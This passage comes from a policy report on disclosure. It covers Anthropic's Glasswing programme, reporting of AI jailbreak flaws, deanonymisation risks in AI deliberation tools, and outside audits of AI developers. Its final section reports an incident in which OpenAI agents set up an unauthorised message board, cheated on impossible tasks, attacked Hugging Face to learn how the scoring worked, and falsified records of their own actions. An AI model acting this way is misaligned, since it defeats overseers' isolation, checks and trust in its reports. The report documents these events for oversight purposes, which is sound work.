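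Secrecy among the partners also caused problems. The partners had originally asked for confidentiality agreements, but Anthropic later loosened these so that partners could share important findings more widely, according to Tech Brew. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for the change because most of them were outside the programme.

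In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access for vetted security teams. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test of what each level allows, in which Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at simulated cyberattacks. Without special access, safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded at the lowest level of access and 34 at the middle level.

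Anthropic says Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* notes that the count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check either number. Mosk's study is more useful because it relies on public records.

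### What happened at the Glasswing firms

Mosk collected 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026 and compared 13 Glasswing firms, including IBM, with two other groups. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. The second was 26 large firms from elsewhere, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. Mosk stopped the second comparison at the end of May because some of these firms may have joined Glasswing in June. Oracle's disclosures, for instance, rose from about 28 per month before the launch to more than 700 per month after June.

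The method compares changes, not levels. If disclosures double at the Glasswing firms and stay flat elsewhere, Mosk attributes the doubling to access to Mythos, on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. The estimate against the Chinese firms was 0.784 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to

increase = e^0.784 − 1 ≈ 1.19, or about 120 per cent

That is roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month, on top of an average of 29. The number of high-impact flaws rose to about 2.5 times its earlier level. When Mosk treated the launch as if it had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should have.

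The extra disclosures seem to have been new discoveries. The typical time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, whereas a backlog of old reports would have lengthened it. The firms' own staff found about 32 flaws per firm each month, up from 4. Vendors also took about as long as before to fix flaws reported by one outside programme. However, that comparison covers only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed, and partners had found many more that they hadn't yet published.

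Mosk then looked at whether attackers used the flaws. The table shows the estimated changes at the Glasswing firms relative to each comparison group.

| | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within a month of publication | Down 0.92 points, from 1.42% | No clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Down 1.24 points, from 1.89% |
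| Share already exploited when published | Down 0.85 points, from 1.20% | Down 0.87 points, from 1.42% |

The falls are large in proportion, but Mosk calls them "suggestive rather than established", because only 13 firms had access and exploitation is rare. They also don't mean that attacks became less common, since the number of exploited flaws didn't change. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms together published about 340 flaws a month, of which attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, or 1.9 per cent. If the firms publish two-thirds more flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 1.1 per cent, which is roughly what happened.

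Publishing many more flaws could have given attackers many more opportunities, but Mosk found no sign that it did, which is fairly good news. The numbers rule out a very large change in attacks, such as a doubling, but they are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

Many companies pay outside researchers to report flaws. These researchers had no access to Mythos, and they responded by shifting away from Glasswing firms' software. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. Those who had previously worked only on that software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese firms. They were no more likely to stop reporting altogether. Other companies may therefore have benefited indirectly, although part of the decline in reports to the Glasswing firms may have begun before the launch.

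The measured rise in disclosures depends heavily on the comparison group. It was much smaller against the other large firms, though that comparison had only two months of data after the launch. Chinese firms are smaller, follow different disclosure rules and mostly learn of attacks much later. The first evidence that a flaw in their products had been exploited typically appeared 175 days after the flaw was published, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing firms. Anthropic also chose large American firms that may have been ready to make good use of the model. Mosk could see when a vendor released a fix but not when users installed it.

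The study supports giving defenders early access to a powerful search tool. It also shows a drawback, which is that Chinese and Russian firms couldn't use the tool to protect their customers. The study provides much less evidence about how long to withhold the details of a flaw, because Mosk's records leave out flaws that aren't yet public and the study didn't compare similar flaws with different deadlines. Project Zero's move from a 90-day to a 60-day deadline in February 2027 could provide a better test if researchers compare, before and after the change, how many flaws vendors fix in time and how many flaws attackers exploit.

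### When the flaw is in an AI model

Coordinated disclosure relies on a fix that removes the flaw. Software fixes often do, but a flaw in an AI model may be a tendency that developers can only weaken. Suppose a particular wording gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions in 60 per cent of attempts, and further training cuts this to 5 per cent. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts still has a 64 per cent chance of success. The training helps, but there is no clear point at which the wording becomes safe to publish.

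One flaw can also affect many models. Some universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, work on several companies' models. When many programs share a faulty software library, one repair to the library can fix them all, but each AI developer usually has to retrain its own model or adjust its own filters. If six developers each have an 80 per cent chance of finishing within 30 days, the chance that all six do is only 26 per cent. The first to finish could expose the others by publishing the details.

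People who find such a flaw often don't know whom to tell. Anthropic, for instance, says it has one form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats and a separate route for ordinary security flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53, and most forms asked for the model's name but not its version or how the person had accessed it. The paper also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw.

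They propose an open-source reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, which they designed after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It accepts any kind of flaw, including one that involves no attacker, and starts with three questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30. If the answer to the last question is yes, the system directs the person to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the material, because even possessing it can be a crime. Otherwise, it produces a standard machine-readable report, which the person can download or send to several developers, security agencies and databases at once.

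Longpre and colleagues have tried early versions of FLARE-AI with security researchers but haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They acknowledge that collecting reports of unfixed flaws in one place would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, and the person who found the flaw chooses who receives them. Each additional recipient can still leak the details, so someone reporting a universal jailbreak should send the exact wording only to developers whose models it affects. An incident database needs only a general description at first.

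After a researcher reports a flaw to the developer, someone still has to decide when it can be published. One version of the rules for reporting flaws in Anthropic's own systems asks researchers to tell nobody else until Anthropic gives written permission. This gives Anthropic the kind of veto that deadlines are meant to prevent, and it doesn't allow other companies that veto when it reports flaws to them. AI developers should also accept a fixed publication date for flaws in their own systems. If the flaw is only partly fixed by then, the researcher could publish the type of flaw and how often the attack still works, and withhold the attack's exact wording for longer.

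## What can a deliberation system show without exposing the people who took part?

A software flaw can be published safely once it is fixed, but there is no similar fix for opinions. Someone who criticises a local militia in an online consultation may be in danger for as long as the militia exists and can work out who spoke. But participants still need to see some of how the organisers reached the result, or the organisers could report whatever they liked.

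A deliberation system is software that gathers, groups, summarises or mediates the views of many people on a public question. Some systems sort people by how they vote, while others draft a joint statement or interview participants one at a time.

### From many opinions to one result

Polis, an open-source system, sorts participants into opinion groups by whether they agree, disagree or pass on short statements that participants write. People don't have time to vote on every statement, so the software tends to show each person the statements where a vote would best help it place that person in a group.

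Polis also scores how well each statement bridges the groups. As Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, describe it, the score for two groups is

group-informed consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose 300 people discuss a town's car park, and the software puts 240 in group A and 60 in group B.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
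|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build homes on the whole site | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.10 |
| Build on half and plant trees on the rest | 65% | 70% | 66% | 0.46 |

The second statement gets the higher score although fewer people support it, because it has support in both groups.

The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, produces a written statement instead of a map. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how strongly participants would endorse each draft, and the system picks the most promising one. Participants then criticise that draft, and the system revises it. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, notes that more than 5,700 people have taken part in tests of the system, and that over 56 per cent preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

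Remesh is a commercial system that runs live sessions. A moderator asks a question, and each participant submits one answer and votes on a sample of the others. A model then predicts the votes that people didn't have time to cast. So if Remesh reports that 70 per cent of participants agree with an answer, that figure includes predicted votes.

### What participants need to check

Grouping rules can determine whether a minority appears in the result. Twelve people who want better disabled access might form their own group if the software sorts participants into five groups, but be absorbed into a larger one if it sorts them into two. Participants need to know how the software chose the number of groups, which votes it used, and whether slightly different settings would produce different groups. Organisers can publish all of this without identifying anyone.

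Participants also need to know what the organisers left out. Moderators have good reasons to remove spam, abuse and duplicates, but they could also remove an awkward proposal by calling it a duplicate. They could publish the number of removals and the reason for each, along with the removed text unless it is abusive or identifies someone. Zaghouani recommends explaining the filtering rules in advance and letting people appeal.

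Finally, participants need a link from each claim in a summary to the contributions behind it. CMI, a Finnish peace organisation, used an AI tool to sort the views of 150 politically active young people in Yemen. *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (Kufus, 2026) reports that the tool sometimes had trouble distinguishing closely related ideas such as federalism and decentralisation. CMI's staff could correct this because the tool linked its findings to participants' own words.

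A sentence in a summary may resemble a participant's contribution without being based on it. Zaghouani proposes testing this by removing the contribution and having the system write the sentence again. If nothing changes, the contribution probably had little influence. In an invented example, 12 of 200 people ask for wheelchair-accessible vehicles, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". When one of them challenges the sentence, the system offers alternative wordings. Zaghouani hasn't tested the scheme with real participants, and acknowledges that detailed links between contributions and summary sentences may discourage people from speaking candidly.

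### Does seeing other people's experiences help the losers accept a decision?

People on the losing side of a decision may still accept it as fair, which political scientists call losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing people the experiences behind others' views makes this acceptance more likely. They asked 181 people in the United States, recruited through an online research site, to vote on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Every participant then saw all three decisions go against them.

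Some participants had earlier given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system. Some saw a display of the interviewees, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. For each proposal, these participants had to explore three profiles, each with a pseudonym, a short life story and recordings of the person's voice. There were four conditions:

| | Saw the display | Didn't see it |
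|---|---|---|
| Gave an interview | 42 people | 48 people |
| Gave no interview | 44 people | 47 people |

Among people who hadn't given an interview, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to put a typical viewer above about three-quarters of those who didn't see it. Viewers' self-reported understanding of how the group had reached the decision rose by 0.77 standard deviations. Their willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, though this result was less certain. Their support for the policies themselves hardly changed.

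The effect was much smaller for people who had given an interview. The study's estimates imply

gain in trust after an interview = 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18

These people most resemble participants in a real consultation, who have also contributed their views. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and reacted more strongly to losing. The interview did make people feel more heard, by 0.51, even without the display.

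The display combined percentages, written excerpts, life stories and voice recordings, and the study couldn't separate their effects. Organisers therefore don't know whether they need the parts that most threaten privacy to gain people's trust. A colleague could recognise a speaker from a recording, whereas a percentage across all participants exposes almost nobody.

### Working out who said it

In December 2025 Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they used AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned published work. Using widely available AI tools, Li linked 6 of those 24 to specific works. Some of these works were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took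 about four minutes.

Some of the scientists criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills. Others described uses of AI that might break the rules of a journal or an employer. Li warns that more of them may become identifiable as they publish the work they described.

Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised anyone who wanted anonymity to leave out identifying details. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic then clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

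Consent is a serious defence, since adults can choose to speak publicly, but it is worth little if people don't realise how easily someone could trace a published transcript to them. The interviewer began by asking scientists to describe a recent project, and its follow-up questions drew out the details that made some projects recognisable. Scientists could not have followed Anthropic's advice without avoiding the main question. The script for another part of the dataset, covering the general workforce, assured people that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you".

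A larger study followed in February 2026. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how often AI agents could name the people behind online profiles and interviews. They reported two figures:

precision = correct identifications / all identifications the agent offered

recall = correct identifications / all the people it tried to identify

One test used 338 people from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their real names. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the other 87. This means that 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct (its precision), and it correctly identified 67 per cent of the whole group (its recall).

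| People the agent tried to identify | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | 67% | 90% |
| Two smaller sets of Reddit users | 25–52% | 72–90% |
| 33 scientists from Anthropic's interviews | 27% | 82% |

In a separate test, the researchers matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. At 99 per cent precision, they found 45.1 per cent of the matches, while an older method that didn't use language models found 0.1 per cent. In a harder test, where they linked accounts across film discussions on Reddit, they found 2.8 per cent.

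People who link an account to their real name probably take less care to stay anonymous, so the recall figures may be too high for cautious users. The researchers also had to judge for themselves whether they had matched the scientists correctly, and couldn't be certain. Still, the work shows that removing names doesn't reliably protect someone who has given a detailed interview. Answers in the Yemeni consultation averaged 250 words, so a person who answered all ten questions would have given about 2,500 words. Young Yemenis may have published less than scientists, which would make them harder to identify from public sources, but people who know them wouldn't need those sources.

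Votes can identify someone too. If people can agree, disagree or pass, five statements allow 3^5 = 243 combinations of votes. With 300 participants, that averages about 1.2 people per combination. Real opinions cluster, so thirty people might share a common combination while only one person has an unusual one. A neighbour who knows that person's five votes could then find them in a published file and see how they voted on everything else.

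### When a table exposes a whole group

A table can reveal people's opinions even if nobody can tell who made which contribution. Suppose five members of a religious minority live in the town with the car park, and all of them took part.

| | Opinion group A | Opinion group B |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 0 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 240 | 55 |

Anyone who reads the table knows that all five are in group B. If the results also show that only 10 per cent of group B wanted homes on the whole site, readers can guess that each of the five probably didn't. Suppose instead that four were in B and one in A. Outsiders couldn't tell who was in which group, but the member in A would learn that the other four were in B.

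Individual consent doesn't solve this problem. If the organisers publish full records for the four members who agree and a total for all five, readers can subtract to find the fifth member's record. The table can also affect members who took no part, because their neighbours may assume they share the participants' views.

Such small groups are common. UNRCCA's *Youth from Central Asia and Afghanistan Engage in Digital Dialogue* (2025) describes a United Nations session with 40 participants from a region of six countries, an average of fewer than seven per country. The Yemeni consultation recorded each person's party, location, age and gender. Its 150 participants came from seven parties and 17 governorates (provinces), which makes 119 combinations of party and governorate and an average of 1.3 people in each.

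CMI collected no names and let only its own staff see the raw answers. Kufus, who works for CMI, reports only overall results, such as the 8.7 per cent of participants who took a mainly negative view of a proposed political vision for Yemen. That is about 13 people, and their criticism mostly concerned whether the south should become independent. Publishing their parties and provinces could have made some of them easy to identify.

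The parties had nominated the participants, and CMI shared the results with party representatives. A party official who knew that only one nominee came from a certain province could have recognised that person's answer from the province alone, even if the general public couldn't.

### Who might use the information?

The United Nations has used Remesh to consult people in places where being identified could be dangerous. OSESGY, the office of the UN's special envoy for Yemen, described its dialogue there as the first use of this technology in an active UN mediation. CMI's *Practical Guidance for Digital Inclusion* (2026) reports its use in more than 20 settings since then, including Afghanistan, Guatemala and Libya, with up to 1,000 people in a session. An award entry published by IRCAI, an AI research centre, says the dialogues let mediators analyse answers by demographic group in real time.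 This helps mediators notice a minority's concerns, but a hostile government could use the same breakdown to find opponents.

CMI warns that parties to a conflict monitor activists and retaliate against them, and that women and minorities face particular risks. UNSMIL, the UN mission in Libya, quotes a workshop participant who called digital platforms unsafe for an inclusive political process and said state institutions sometimes misused them. Stephanie Williams, a former UN special adviser on Libya, told Rita Costa that online hate speech, disinformation and foreign interference had put women negotiators in danger. None of these sources describes anyone tracing a participant through a UN dialogue.

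A state can compare answers with phone records or a census. It may also tolerate mistakes, so it could use a method that names the wrong person one time in ten and punish innocent people as well as the actual speakers. An employer has less data but knows its employees' projects, shifts and complaints. A nurse who describes a staffing shortage on a particular night may be anonymous to everyone except her manager.

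A local majority may be able to identify and punish participants without any technology, because its members know who lives where and can refuse to trade with people whose views they dislike. *Conversational Agents to Facilitate Deliberation on Harmful Content in WhatsApp Groups* (Agarwal, Shahid and Vashistha, 2024) reports interviews with 21 people in India about a chatbot that would gather opinions on harmful messages in group chats. The interviewees preferred anonymous discussion because it would let them avoid confronting other members. Earlier research cited in the paper found that close ties and deference to elders kept people from speaking openly. Organisers should therefore check whether a well-informed neighbour could identify participants from a planned publication, as well as whether a stranger could do so using information online.

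### What secrecy lets organisers and infiltrators do

If organisers hide everything that might expose someone, they can also hide manipulation. Fulay and colleagues' experiment shows how convincing an arranged result can be. They selected real interviews to create false majorities, so that supporters of a proposal saw mostly opponents and opponents saw mostly supporters. One participant doubted the percentages but decided that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own voice among them. An organiser could likewise use authentic testimony to make a false total believable.

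Infiltrators can exploit anonymity from outside. In the car park example, suppose a developer creates 60 fake accounts that vote like group B on everything except the plan to build homes on the whole site, which they support. If the software puts them in group B, support there rises from 6 of 60 people to 66 of 120, or 55 per cent. The plan's score becomes

0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52

The plan now beats the compromise on 0.46. Its overall support would have risen only from 78 to 82 per cent. A score that gives small groups more influence also gives infiltrators a reason to join them. Keeping the formula secret would hinder outsiders a little, but it would also prevent honest participants from seeing the risk.

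CMI acknowledges that anonymous participation can let in people who want to wreck a peace process, and recommends verification and, where possible, an initial meeting in person. Verification creates a list of names that somebody could steal or demand. To reduce that risk, one organisation could check who is eligible and issue single-use codes, while another collects the answers without learning who received which code. As long as the two organisations don't share their records, an attacker would need both sets to connect names with opinions.

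### Publishing reasons or proceedings

Organisers can publish who said what and how each person voted, or they can publish the reasons for the result. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge calls these transparency in process and transparency in rationale. Publishing reasons is usually much safer, since a report can explain that people rejected a road because it would cut off a school, without revealing which parent raised the point.

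The political theorist Simone Chambers argued in *Behind Closed Doors* (2004) that both publicity and secrecy can make deliberation worse. Speakers with a public audience may flatter it instead of thinking a problem through. In private they can admit doubts and change their minds, but they may also settle for arguments that serve only the people in the room. Publishing the reasons for a result helps with such self-serving arguments because the organisers have to defend the result to people who weren't there.

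Fulay and colleagues also interviewed 22 of their participants. Several wanted to know why a proposal had failed, and one objected that "the majority supported it" wasn't a reason. Participants also asked to see who had voted and how. Publishing vote totals and a fair account of the arguments would meet much of this demand without linking votes to individuals.

Organisers could also invent reasons afterwards. A town might report that residents opposed the road for environmental reasons when most had complained about the contractor. To detect this, an independent reviewer has to compare the published reasons with the original contributions.

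### Comparing the remedies

No single measure protects participants while still letting them check the result.

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group sizes | Singling people out in a small group | A large group whose members all agree |
| Paraphrase | Recognition from voice or wording | Facts that identify the speaker; changes of meaning |
| Delay | Retaliation during a vote or negotiation | Later identification; objections that come too late |
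| Trusted reviewers | Public release of raw contributions | Leaks and biased reviewers |
| Private receipts | Misrepresenting a participant without their knowledge | Someone forcing the participant to show the receipt |

If the town hides any group smaller than ten, it protects the five members of the religious minority, provided readers can't recover the number by subtraction. But if the minority had 40 members and all were in group B, the table would meet the size rule and still expose all 40. Differential privacy wouldn't help much either, because the pattern would remain if any one person left. The town also has to check how opinions are spread within each group and merge or omit a row if nearly everyone in it agrees. However, this could hide a minority's agreement when its members may want the council to see it.

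Paraphrasing removes a distinctive phrase or accent, but a paraphrase that keeps the facts may still identify the speaker. Li found that matches relied partly on the meaning of what people described, not only on their exact wording. A village's only midwife is still recognisable in a paraphrase that mentions "the village midwife". Changing this to "a health worker" protects her better but may leave out the reason her opinion mattered. She should see the wording before publication and be able to correct or withdraw it.

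Delaying disclosure works less well for opinions than for software flaws, which can be fixed before they are made public. A delay can protect participants until an election or ceasefire is over. After that, new publications and better AI tools may make them easier to identify, and a hostile government may have replaced a tolerant one. Organisers should publish the summary early enough for people to challenge it. They could hold back quotations for longer and delete raw answers they no longer need.

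Trusted reviewers can check the grouping, the removed statements and the links to sources without releasing them. They don't have to read everything. The tool in Yemen extracted 1,742 arguments. If 5 per cent of them misrepresented what someone said, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, because

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

Who reviews the raw answers matters more than how large the sample is. The Yemeni parties, for example, would have been poor reviewers because they had nominated the members who gave the answers. A university or a foreign peace organisation might be safer, and participants could help choose the reviewer.

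A private receipt shows each person how the system recorded and used their contribution. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that does something similar. AI agents interview people and then deliberate on their behalf, and each week the platform emails each user about one of their agent's recent actions. It prioritizes the actions most likely to misrepresent the user, who can edit or withdraw what the agent wrote.

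Such checks are needed because in one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase. But the agents also keep a lasting record of each user's views and consult it in every discussion. If that record leaked, it would reveal far more about the user than their vote on a single issue, such as a car park.

Receipts also create a risk of coercion, because an employer or a party official can demand to see one. In a town consultation, a receipt might safely show someone's votes and opinion group while they are logged in. In a conflict zone, it should confirm only that the system counted their contribution. Reviewers still have to look for fake participants, because receipts can't reveal them. If no combination of measures makes taking part safe enough, CMI advises organisers to return to traditional methods.

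## Can auditors be shown what the public is not?

AI developers can let outside auditors examine information about a model's internals that they can't publish, and the auditors can report whether the developer's public account is fair. This is a form of graded access, which means giving different audiences different amounts of information about the same system. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to account publicly for its decisions, but that some of the evidence would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the evidence to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

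### Four ways to show an auditor more

A developer can let auditors inspect its systems on site. In July and August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI to examine the software that monitors its agents. They were escorted and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This makes it hard to copy files, though visitors can still remember what they read.

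Auditors can also get de facto white-box access through an interface that runs each test on the developer's servers and returns only the results. The results can still reveal something about the model's design. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model gives to possible next words may be able to work out its size and part of its structure.

Developers can vet researchers and limit what each one sees. Charnock and colleagues list measures that other industries already use, such as background checks, confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file a researcher opens.

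Finally, auditors can write a confidential report and publish a shorter one. METR did this with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning traces, and each company received a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public version, but METR says they had no editorial control.

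### What each level lets an auditor conclude

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels for evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can conclude | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | That the model has a dangerous ability or weakness, if a test brings it out; a clean result means much less | Working attacks on the safeguards, but little about the design |
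| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | The same, with fewer missed abilities, because tests can aim at likely weak points | Also the model's size and structure, and details of its safeguards |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | The most accurate estimate of what the model could do, including after someone retrains it | Also training methods, flaws in the filters and, if the interface is insecure, the weights |

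They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a model significantly more capable than the last, and AL3 when abilities have increased sharply or the release decision depends on the results.

Brundage and colleagues ask instead how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover the whole company as well as its models.

| Level | Basis for the conclusions | Status in January 2026 |
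|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly assess one system | The best current practice, and their recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Their near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
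| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor with white-box access to a model could therefore still offer little assurance if the company chose the model and supplied all the background information. The higher assurance levels also call for governance records and staff interviews, so a leak could expose a company's plans and its employees' criticisms as well as its technology.

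An audit's conclusion, at any level, goes out of date when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking tasks when about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they saw over six days on the premises.

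OpenAI gave the auditors about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The auditors also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't query the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too.

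The investigation was originally planned for two days. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search finds attackers but can miss what led up to the attack. After the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI sent 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

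They also tested whether the new data were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on that board.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they worked together on ways to cheat. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though every case the investigators found was a small test that was easy to spot.

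The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. It missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two datasets. Copies of the same model were also about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. Overseers who ask for more transcripts should also ask for the time and staff to read them.

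### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. It removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, along with some figures about the agents. It also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the reasoning traces, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

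The agreed scope left out more than the redactions did. It covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour over dates that OpenAI chose. It excluded what an overseer would most need to know to prevent another attack: whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how training had produced the behaviour and whether the planned repairs were adequate. METR had wanted more, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that it wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

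OpenAI also published its own report. OpenAI drew on the outsiders' work, so the two investigations were not independent, though Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes them as parallel. The outsiders didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to check it.

At Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI had also described earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to its own systems, which were outside the investigators' scope. The outside report, written by people OpenAI didn't employ, added a detailed account of why the agents joined the attack and how they organised it. For everything else about the incident, the public still has to rely on OpenAI.

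### What came of the September pledges

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can follow a model from training onwards.

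On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed evaluators with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The companies then had to settle what the evaluators could publish. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

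Ten days later, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the generous terms. Anthropic has two lower tiers for other evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission, while those in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, can't.

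OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares two of these agreements with METR's terms at Anthropic, based on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and press reports.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
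| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, except for customer data, legal advice and usually model architecture | Models, code, training data and reasoning traces relevant to agreed claims | A handful of models with their reasoning traces; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat the team as colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
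| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance | Redaction of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redaction of non-public information; no results about internal-only models |
| Right to discuss redactions | Can say publicly that they are excessive | Can explain how they affect the conclusions | Can say if they affected the conclusions |

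METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower job than METR had proposed. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but observes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety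 rules.

Anthropic's terms match its pledge much more closely. How well either company's terms work will depend on what that company redacts when it dislikes an evaluator's conclusion.

### When the developer chooses the auditor

A developer can pick a lenient auditor, or decline to invite a harsh one back. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual researchers and decides which employees they can meet. A company should screen researchers for security risks and conflicts of interest, but it can also use that power to keep out a critic.

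Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

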